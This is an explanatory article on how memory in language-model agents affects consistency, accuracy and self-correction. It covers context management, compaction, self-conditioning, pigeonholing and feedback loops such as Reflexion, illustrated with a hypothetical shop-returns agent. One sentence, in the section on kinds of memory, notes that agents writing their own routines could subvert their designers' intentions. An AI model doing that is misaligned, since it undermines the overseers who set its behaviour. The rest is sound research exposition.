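# Memory in language-model agents: how retained context affects consistency and self-correction

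## What an agent's memory is and how to judge it

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Agents write software, handle customers' requests and operate other programs, sometimes over hundreds of steps. An agent's memory is what it keeps from earlier steps and tasks and uses in later ones. Developers add memory so that an agent does not have to solve the same problem again or repeat a mistake. But stored text can be wrong, and an agent that relies on a wrong record may repeat the error more consistently than an agent with no record. An agent can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, so a test of memory has to measure consistency and accuracy separately.

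### The agent loop

The *context* is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. At each step, the program around the model assembles a context from the instructions, the task and the history of earlier steps. The model outputs an action, such as a search query or a command. The environment (a website, a database, a simulated kitchen) returns an observation, such as a page or an error message. The program then adds both to the history. The full sequence of actions and observations for one task is the agent's *trajectory*.

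Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π takes the new input xₜ, the current goals gₜ and whatever the reading procedure R selects from the memory Mₜ, and produces the action aₜ. The procedure U then combines the old memory with the input, the action, the observation oₜ and any reward or score rₜ to make the memory for the next step. If the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, π is the same at every step, so earlier steps can affect later ones only through M or through changes the agent has made in the outside world. The agent's actions affect what goes into M, and M affects later actions, so Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

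*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless", meaning that nothing persists from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, a program sends the full conversation history with every request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation thread until five minutes after its last request. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". It can also store conversations, but when a developer chains responses together, all the earlier input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) still count as input, and the developer pays for them again. Server-side storage changes who keeps the text, but the model still needs it as input each time.

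### Kinds of memory

Suppose an agent handles returns for an online shop, much like the one *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates to test customer-service agents. A customer wants to return a water bottle.

1. The context holds the shop's policy and the customer's request. The agent looks up the order. The observation is the order and the customer's profile, which lists one payment method, a gift card.
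2. The context now holds the order and the profile as well. The agent submits the return but, out of habit, asks for a refund to a credit card. The observation is an error: payment method not found.
3. The context now holds the failed attempt and the error. The agent resubmits the return with the gift card, and the shop accepts it.

The history that made the third step possible is *short-term memory*, which is what the agent carries from step to step within one task, as a running history or a summary of it. Du defines it as whatever fits in the current context, while Sumers and colleagues define it as a data structure that persists across model calls, from which the program selects a part to show the model. Under the second definition, short-term memory can include information that the model does not see at a given step.

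*Long-term memory* is text that the program stores outside the context and brings back in a later task or session. An hour after the water-bottle case, a different customer, who paid by PayPal, wants to return a lamp. The agent starts with a fresh context, and if it has kept nothing, it may well try a credit card again and get the same error. The water-bottle case could leave three kinds of long-term memory. An *episodic* memory would be the record of the case, including the failed attempt. A *semantic* memory would be the fact that refunds can go only to a payment method in the customer's profile. A *procedural* memory would be a routine for looking up the order, reading the payment method from the profile and then submitting the return. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the three as "what happened", "what is known" and "how to act".

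The terms come from psychology. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Memory to AI Memory*, illustrate the human versions with remembering one's lunch, knowing that the Earth is round, and riding a bicycle. The terms don't always fit agents neatly. An agent's procedural memory, for instance, is partly in the model's weights and partly in the code around it. If the weights are fixed, only the code and any written routines can change. Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory much riskier than writing facts or episodes, because a new routine can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

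*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the scheme of Sumers and colleagues, which it calls the standard reference, for distinguishing semantic from episodic memory without giving them different rules for change. Different rules would matter in the shop. If the shop starts allowing refunds to any card, someone should replace the stored rule at once, however often the agent has used it. The record of the water-bottle case would remain a true account of what happened that day, so someone would only need to decide whether it is still worth keeping.

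### Four operations, and how deployed agents carry them out

A long-term memory needs four operations. The agent or its program *writes* an entry, *retrieves* it into the context for a later task, *updates* it when it turns out to be incomplete or wrong, and *deletes* it. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues noted that researchers had studied adding to memory far more than modifying or deleting entries.

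Deployed products now support all four operations, often with ordinary files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory and a handful of commands. Claude retrieves with a "view" command, writes with "create" and "insert", updates by replacing one string with another, and deletes files it no longer needs. Claude requests these operations, and the developer's application executes them. In a typical exchange, a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket, and Claude lists the directory, finds a file of guidelines, opens it, and then replies. The interface automatically adds an instruction telling Claude to view the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context might disappear at any moment.

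Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps two sets of files. Users write standing instructions in one, and Claude writes its own notes in the other, including corrections and project deadlines. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first, at the start of every session, and Claude opens the detailed notes only when it needs them. A note can therefore be on disk without influencing a given session. For agents that run on Anthropic's own infrastructure, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that appears to the agent as a directory and saves a version of every change. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a related feature, in research preview, that reads a store together with past transcripts and produces a new, reorganized store. This kind of rewriting is known as consolidation.

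Other companies rely less on the agent to manage its memory while it works. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, as of May 2026 the company's coding agent, Codex, generated memories in the background, turning a conversation into local files after it had been idle for some time. The code-hosting company GitHub stores each fact about a project with citations to the code that supports it, and its coding assistant, Copilot, compares those citations with the current code before using the fact. GitHub deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days. Checking citations suits facts about code, which an agent can look up again, but it would help the returns agent less because its evidence is a conversation that has ended.

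### Why stored text also acts as an example

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. If the text contains several questions, each answered in the same form, followed by one more question, the most likely continuation is an answer in that form. The model learns the pattern from the context, without any change to its weights, so researchers call this *in-context learning*. They call the worked examples *demonstrations* or *few-shot examples*.

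Some designers use memory for this purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists successful trajectories among the contents of episodic memory, as examples for an agent to retrieve when a similar task comes up. But any text in the context can have the same effect, even if the designer didn't mean it as an example. Suppose the returns agent retrieves the whole water-bottle record while it handles the lamp. The record contains a useful fact, that the payment method has to match the profile, but it also shows a return that ended with a refund to a gift card. If the agent applies the fact, it will refund the lamp to PayPal, but if it repeats the earlier pattern, it will try a gift card and fail. The record also includes the credit-card error, and a model's error rate can rise when its context contains its own earlier errors (an effect called self-conditioning).

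The model has no separate record of what it did to check such text against. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier assistant messages in a conversation need not have come from Claude. A developer can write them, and the model receives them in the same form as its real replies.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, looked for this copying in three agents: one that writes code to query health records, one that plans driving trajectories and one that classifies network attacks. Each agent retrieved the stored cases most similar to its current task and used them as demonstrations. The more similar the retrieved task was to the current one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output. They called this experience-following. Some of this correlation would appear without copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers.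 The correlation is still what we would expect from in-context learning, and it means that correct records help more, and incorrect ones do more harm, when they closely match the current task.

### Consistency, accuracy and self-correction

*Accuracy* is the share of an agent's outputs that are right. *Consistency* is agreement between its outputs across steps or repeated runs, whether or not they are right. A returns agent that sends every refund to a gift card is perfectly consistent but wrong for most customers. *Self-correction* is when an agent replaces its own wrong output with a right one. The agent in the water-bottle case corrected itself with help from *external feedback*, which is information from outside the model, in this case an error message. An agent that often revises its answers may be turning right ones into wrong ones, so an evaluator has to count changes in both directions.

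Two measures help separate consistency from accuracy. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. Evaluators average both over tasks. pass@k suits work where a checker can pick out a good attempt, such as code with a test suite, while pass^k suits work like customer service, where each customer gets one attempt that should succeed.

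Two hypothetical agents each attempt ten tasks. The coin-toss agent succeeds on every task with probability 0.6, independently on each run, so its pass@4 is 1 − 0.4⁴, about 0.97, and its pass^4 is 0.6⁴, about 0.13. The all-or-nothing agent always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on the other four, so extra runs don't change its results and both measures equal 0.6. The table also includes outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time on every task.

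| Agent | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The all-or-nothing agent is more consistent than the coin-toss agent but no more accurate, and memory can turn a coin-toss agent into an all-or-nothing one. This happens if the coin-toss agent stores its first answer to each task and copies it on every later run. On average, six of the ten stored answers are right, so accuracy stays at 0.6 while pass^4 rises from 0.13 to 0.6. Anyone who looked only at pass^4 would report a large improvement. But pass@4 falls from 0.97 to 0.6, because the agent no longer finds the right answers it used to reach on a second or third try.

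Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on their retail tasks, with a pass^8 of about 25%. If every run had an independent 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have handled some tasks dependably and others erratically. The 2026 model GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same mixture on *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, with a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on one group of 48 tasks. On another group of 18 tasks both figures were zero because the model failed every run. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and concluded that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

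An evaluator runs each task n times, counts c successes, and estimates pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). With five successes in eight runs, the pass^4 estimate is 5/70, or 0.07, whereas raising 5/8 to the fourth power would give 0.15. Measuring outcome consistency also requires many runs. With only four per task, chance streaks would raise the coin-toss agent's expected score from 0.04 to 0.28.

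Memory makes these estimates harder to trust. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the estimates assume exchangeable trials, which requires that earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged. An agent that writes to its memory on one run and reads it on the next breaks that assumption. The evaluator can restore the memory to the same starting state before every run, or report the runs in order and treat them as a learning curve.

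### The test environments

Most experiments on agent memory use a small set of shared environments:

- **ALFWorld** is a text game of household chores, such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it in a cabinet.
- **WebShop** is a simulated online store with over a million products, where the score depends on how well the agent's purchase matches a written request.
- **ScienceWorld** is a text simulation of primary-school science, in which an agent might have to boil a substance or find out whether it conducts electricity.
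- **AppWorld** simulates everyday apps such as email, payments and music; the agent writes code to operate them, and automatic tests inspect the result.
- **GAIA** asks questions that take web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, each with one short answer that a grader can check.
- **ARC-AGI**, in its original form, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid.

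## Choosing how much of the running history to keep

At every step, the program around the model sets how much of the current task's history goes into the context. Leaving text out saves money and space, but the agent may need that text later. Keeping everything means keeping the agent's own mistakes, and a model that reads its own mistakes may make more of them.

### Forms of short-term memory

Suppose a customer has twelve items to send back and says in the first message that the lamp should be exchanged, not refunded. The returns agent reaches the lamp at step 80.

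With a *full transcript*, the program puts every earlier action and observation into the context, so the request about the lamp is still there. But the context grows with every step. If each step adds 500 tokens, the hundredth context contains 50,000 tokens. The hundred contexts together contain about 2.5 million, because each one repeats all the earlier steps.

A *sliding window* keeps only the most recent steps, usually along with the standing instructions. A window of ten steps would cut the total to under half a million tokens, but the lamp request would drop out of the context within a dozen steps.

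An agent can also keep a *running summary*, which the model rewrites at each step using the old summary and the newest observation. This keeps the context short, but any rewrite can drop the lamp request. If each rewrite keeps the request with probability 0.99, the request has a 45% chance of lasting 80 steps. False statements can also persist from one summary to the next.

*Compaction* needs far fewer rewrites. The program keeps the full transcript until the context is nearly full, then replaces the older part with a summary. The lamp request might be summarized once or twice instead of eighty times. Exact details such as order numbers and error messages are still easy to lose, and because compaction is triggered by length, it may happen halfway through a subtask. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents such as Claude Code,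 Codex and Cursor use strategies of this kind, and also discard old tool outputs and reasoning or move them out of the context.

Dropping earlier reasoning leaves the actions and their results in place. The agent can then see, for example, that it refunded a kettle in two parts but not why, so it may have to work that out again. Dropping old observations leaves a record of which file the agent opened but not of what was in it.

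That second kind of loss can do surprisingly little harm. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) ran a coding agent with five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Omitting older observations cost half as much as keeping the full history, and the agent solved about as many problems as it did when a language model summarized the history. Combining the two methods cost 7% less than omission alone and 11% less than summaries alone. Omission may suit coding unusually well because an agent can reopen a file whose contents it has lost, whereas the returns agent could recover the lamp request only by asking the customer again.

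### How far an agent gets before its first error

The longer the task, the more these choices matter. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a deliberately simple model of a long task. Every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and a single wrong step fails the whole task. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. The *horizon* H is the length at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s:

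pᴴ = s

H ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The horizon is rounded up to a whole step. For a success rate of s = 0.5, a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 gives a horizon of 69 steps, and p = 0.999 gives 693. For an 80% success rate, the horizon at p = 0.99 is only 23 steps. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon at s = 0.5 is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains on short benchmarks can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

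Real agents break both assumptions. The returns agent in the water-bottle case made an error, read the error message and recovered, so one wrong step did not fail the task. Nor does accuracy have to stay constant. Take an invented agent that errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% of steps after that. It reaches step t without an error with probability 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, so its chance of an error at step t is

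0.05 − 0.04 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹

Over 100 steps, this sums to 5 − 4(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 2.5 expected errors, compared with 1.0 for an agent whose error rate stayed at 1%.

Both agents have the same 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, and the same horizon of 69 steps, because they differ only after the first error. The horizon formula therefore doesn't measure this kind of decline. The extra errors all occur in the 63% of runs with at least one error, where the average rises from 1.6 errors to 3.9, so an agent that could have repaired one or two mistakes now has about four to repair.

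### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models, using a task whose steps are all easy and alike. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the program gives the model a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and outputs the new total. For example, if the words are "apple" (5), "lemon" (7) and "grape" (−4), the correct outputs are 5, 12 and 8. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

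A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even when that total was already wrong. For example, if a model wrote 13 instead of 12 and then had to subtract 4, 9 was a correct answer. This scoring made it possible to measure accuracy after an error, which the horizon formula does not cover.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. If it had stayed constant, it would have had to be below about 95.5% to produce errors in that many runs.

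As a run gets longer, the context grows and the model's errors accumulate in it. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled what share of them were wrong. When the history is entirely correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the context. At turn 100, all the histories are equally long, so any lower accuracy after a history with more errors is due to those errors.

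Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a correct history, and it fell further as the share of injected errors rose. Larger models largely avoided the drop after a correct history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 in that case, but their accuracy still fell as injected errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same source, since in both cases the model outputs a likely continuation of its context. Larger models are better at this, and a likely continuation of a context full of wrong totals is another wrong total.

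Reasoning before each answer made a large difference, but only in models trained to do it. Qwen3 models with *thinking* switched on, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The setup also removed earlier reasoning from the history, so either the training or the removal could explain the result. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not have the same effect. When the program removed their earlier reasoning, they stopped reasoning, apparently because the history now showed only answers. When Sinha and colleagues left reasoning in the history and put errors into it, Gemma3 models still self-conditioned.

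Prompting models to check their own work did not solve the problem either. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models did better early on, but the checks used so many tokens that the context filled up sooner and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

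A sliding window did help. Gemma3-12B lasted longer on the task as the window shrank, presumably because it saw fewer of its own errors. Sinha and colleagues caution that this worked because their task needs no distant history. The model needs only the last total, the next word and the dictionary, which must stay in the context. The returns agent does need its older history, and a window would remove the lamp request along with the old errors.

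They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are suggestive at best. An agent may repeat a failed action because its history contains that action or because it has no better idea, and researchers can't tell which from the record of a failed run. They can test the effect of the history by changing it. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) inserted failed actions into ALFWorld histories, and success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than with neutral text of the same length.

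Self-conditioning doesn't always appear. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison over 36 turns in which nine models saw either their own earlier answers or the correct ones. It found no difference between the two histories under light prompts. Under an over-specified prompt, models that saw their own answers got worse within ten turns and never recovered. Once a model had replied with a bare acknowledgment, that reply entered its context and made another one more likely. Here the damage depended on instructions that led the model to give a poor answer early on.

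### Losing count

The running-sum task combines several abilities, which Sinha and colleagues also tested separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers, even over long runs, but their accuracy slipped when they had to carry a total from one turn to the next. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured similar abilities together within the same runs.

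Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The running count tests whether the model can carry a value forward, copying and adding test *local processing* of the current message, and the duplicates test whether it recognizes a code from much earlier in the history. The model's own answers stayed in the context throughout.

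In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never lost count. Local processing errors stayed at roughly 0.4% of steps. Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The model failed to recognize codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and it increasingly reported new codes as duplicates.

Then Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. The block appeared only with the current message and never entered the history. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, and in all 20 again on a second machine. Serval found no clear effect on local processing, although the data could not rule out a moderate one, so checking only the sums would have missed the failure.

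When Serval gave the model a list of the codes it had already seen, the model made about a quarter as many duplicate errors on one machine, but it lost count in every run. All four kinds of added text that Serval tried, including a repeat of the rules, made the model lose count in at least some runs. Retrieval also puts extra text in front of the current message, so a memory that helps an agent recognize old cases could make it lose its place in the current one.

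Serval also tested where the model was getting its count. Partway through each run, the program changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. In a second set of 20 runs, a line giving the last correct count appeared before every message after the change, and the model always returned to the right count, usually at the next step.

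The same line also kept the irrelevant blocks from disrupting the count. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the blocks alone and in none when the line accompanied every message. Neutral text of the same length didn't help (19 of 20 runs failed). A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of 15 runs that got one, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, and four of those eight later lost it again.

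Serval hypothesizes that designers should state an important value explicitly and often instead of leaving the model to copy it from its own history. The experimental program supplied the correct count, so a real agent would need an equally trustworthy source. Ordinary code could do this for the returns agent by counting the items processed, but it has no such simple way to track whether the customer is satisfied. The evidence comes from one small model, run without thinking, on a counter that only goes up by one.

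### When early answers stay in the conversation

In the running-sum task, each wrong total is an answer to a different question, but an agent that retries a task sees its own wrong answer to the same question. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested this with ten models. They put a question and a wrong answer into the conversation one or more times, as if the model had given that answer, and then asked the question again with no hint that anything was wrong. They use "pigeonholing" to mean the way such a context narrows a model's answers and lowers their quality.

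On spatial reasoning problems, wrong earlier answers in the context cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. Gemini's accuracy fell even though it had a thinking budget, so the protection that Sinha and colleagues found in Qwen3 does not extend to every thinking model and task. Repeated wrong answers lowered accuracy further. In three small open models, one wrong answer reduced accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%. Being able to solve a problem without the wrong answers in context offered little protection.

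Much of the loss came from copying. Seven open models received the same wrong answer ten times on difficult four-option science questions. When they got a question wrong, they chose that answer between 75% and 99% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. The injected answers were chosen at random, so the models were repeating mistakes they might never have made themselves.

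The models also became more consistent. Gemma-2-9B varied its choices over 50 attempts at a question when the context contained no earlier answer, but made the same choice every time after ten copies of a wrong answer. Responses also became less varied when the answer in the context was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced between 3 and 27 different programs for each of three coding problems. With five copies of a working solution in the conversation, it produced the same program 50 times out of 50. An agent whose first answer was wrong is therefore much less likely to get a different result by retrying in the same conversation.

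Nam and colleagues tried to make models less affected by earlier mistakes by adding synthetic ones to conversations during reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Compared with the same training without mistakes, this raised accuracy by an average of 43% in relative terms after wrong answers from the assistant, and by 60% after a wrong suggestion from a user. The gains were uneven. With three wrong answers in the context, Gemma-2-2B went from 4% to 34% on the hard science questions, while Qwen3-4B gained nothing on average across the logical reasoning tests. Training mostly restored the accuracy that models would have had without the bad context, and did not reliably improve their self-correction over several attempts.

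In ordinary conversations, models make errors without anyone injecting them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but only the last message mentions that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before that message then has to abandon its answer, because the correct one is five hours.

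Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Rewording the instruction did not explain the drop, since models kept about 95% of their performance when all the pieces arrived in a single message. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations because, as Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version, a model got credit for its best answer at any point.

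Models mainly became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores. The 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled. This result is compatible with pigeonholing, where models became more consistent. Nam and colleagues gave every run the same wrong answer, so the runs converged on it. In the experiments of Laban and colleagues, each run started with its own guess. If a model sticks to its first guess, its answers will be consistent within each conversation but vary from one conversation to the next.

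Laban and colleagues also tested a fix that an agent's program could easily apply. After the last piece, the user restated everything in one message. GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the piecemeal conversations, 76.6 after the restatement, and 90.9 when given the same message with no earlier conversation. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers, must account for the 14-point difference. Repeating all the known pieces on every turn raised the score only to 65.3.

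The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the models could later mistake for the user's requests. A wrong answer in a conversation may contain a page of plausible requirements that nobody stated, whereas in the running-sum task it was only a number.

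Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 on conversations in which the user's wishes change instead of just becoming clearer, and found relative drops of up to roughly 30%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

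When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban's team recommends having the model summarize all the user's requests and starting a new conversation from that summary. This is a form of compaction, but the trigger is a failing conversation rather than a full context, and the summary leaves out the model's answers.

### Leaving out the model's own replies

If the model's earlier replies cause the problem, the program could leave them out. Huang and colleagues tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots. They gave four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, either the full history or a reduced one, and had GPT-5 judge which response was better.

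Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best and often beat keeping the full history. Keeping only the latest exchange was often good enough. Both used about an eighth as much context as the full history. Keeping the user's messages but none of the replies lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. In one conversation, a user received code for plotting data one way, then asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from the old code that caused a bug, but wrote correct code when the old code wasn't in its context.

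These results may overstate how well short histories work. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues collected, 36% of the later requests made sense on their own, so including the history could help little with them. Steps in an agent's task usually depend more closely on one another.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used conversations from Laban and colleagues in which the history does matter because the user gives the instructions piece by piece. All five models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, still did worse than with complete instructions. They then replaced each model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again.

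The average gain was small, 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to other programs and fell by 0.13 on coding tasks. A likely reason is that an early draft of a program contains work worth keeping, whereas a premature call is mostly a wrong guess. The effect also varied by model, and DeepSeek V3.2 did clearly worse without its replies. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 51% of the conversations that had failed succeeded after the change, while 15% of those that had succeeded failed. The gains don't seem to come from the shorter context, because Li and colleagues got almost the same result in a smaller test where they padded the replacements to the word count of the original replies.

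Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. About 32% of the replacements improved the final score, 11% lowered it and the rest made no difference. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it. A sliding window, which selects by distance alone, would therefore discard helpful replies along with harmful ones. The researchers could identify the harmful replies only by rerunning each conversation and scoring the result, and an agent in the middle of a task does not yet have a final score.

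## Feeding earlier predictions and feedback into the next step

Many agents find out how one attempt went before they make the next, for example when a test fails, a customer complains, or the true value of a forecast quantity becomes known. After each prediction, the program can obtain feedback, have the model write a note about what to do differently, and put the note into the context for the next prediction. The note helps if the feedback was right and the model drew the right conclusion from it.

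### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Two methods from 2023 set the pattern for this approach. In Reflexion, by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, an agent attempts a task and learns whether it succeeded. If it failed, it writes a short reflection on why and tries again with its reflections in the context. The feedback comes mainly from outside the model, such as whether the agent completed a household task in ALFWorld or whether a program it wrote passed the tests, though the model writes some of those tests itself. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it, so all the feedback comes from the model.

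Reflexion's feedback also arrives only after an episode ends, as QpiAI (2026), a company presenting a rival method, points out. The agent then uses its self-criticism on the next trial, so the returns agent could not use it to fix the case it was working on.

Even reliable feedback can tell an agent that it failed without telling it why. This happens in ALFWorld, where the agent has to work out the reason for a failure itself. *Honest Lying*, a study of Reflexion-style agents, identified 16 ALFWorld environments in which the agent kept relying on the same mistaken reflections. None of its 121 reflections in those environments mentioned the object that the task was about. The environment restarted with the correct task on every trial, but the agent kept acting on its stored misreading. Removing the reflections showed that they were harmful in some environments.

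One way to address this is to give the agent better evidence about what it should have done. *Experience Memory Graph* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) compares failed trajectories with successful expert ones in advance and stores the differences as corrections. It reports higher success than reflection methods on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, without repeated trials at test time. Unlike a Reflexion agent, however, its agent needs expert trajectories.

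### LLM-as-RNN, step by step

Reflexion retries one task, but many agents face a sequence of related predictions, each with its own answer. *LLM-as-RNN* (Lu, Tamo and colleagues, 2026) builds the loop for this case. The name refers to recurrent neural networks, which carry a fixed-size set of numbers from one step to the next. The language model instead carries a short text, the *memory state*, and rewrites it after every prediction.

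Let hₜ₋₁ be the memory state before step t, xₜ the new input, and I the standing instructions. The model f predicts, a critic g evaluates the prediction against a reference Rₜ, and the model rewrites the memory:

ŷₜ = f(I, hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

eₜ = g(ŷₜ, Rₜ)

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, ŷₜ, eₜ)

The first memory state is empty. If a new state exceeds a fixed number of tokens, the model compresses it. The update prompt includes an instruction for the model to find and rewrite beliefs that the feedback eₜ contradicts. Those beliefs would remain in a memory that only grows.

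The critic has two modes. In the *supervised mode*, Rₜ contains the true answer, and the feedback gives both the answer the model should have predicted and the one it predicted instead. In the *open-ended mode*, Rₜ is a set of guidelines, and a language model evaluates the prediction against them without access to the true answer.

Suppose the returns agent also predicts how many days each refund will take, and the critic knows the true answers. With an empty memory, the agent predicts three days because the shop's policy promises three.

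| Refund | Prediction | True answer | Error | Memory after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card | 3 days | 1 day | 2 | Refunds are faster than the policy says: 1 day |
| Credit card | 1 day | 5 days | 4 | Gift cards take 1 day, credit cards 5 |
| Credit card | 5 days | 6 days | 1 | Gift cards take 1 day, credit cards 5 to 6 |
| Gift card | 1 day | 1 day | 0 | No change |

The errors add up to seven days, compared with nine for an agent with no memory, which would have predicted three days every time. But on the second refund, memory made the prediction worse, because the model had drawn too broad a lesson from a single gift card. The next feedback let it narrow that lesson.

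Now suppose a model judges the predictions against the shop's policy. The first prediction matches the policy, so the judge approves it, and the memory records that refunds take three days. The agent predicts three days for all four refunds. Its errors again add up to nine, the same as without memory. The predictions all agree, and the memory now holds a false claim that the judge has approved four times.

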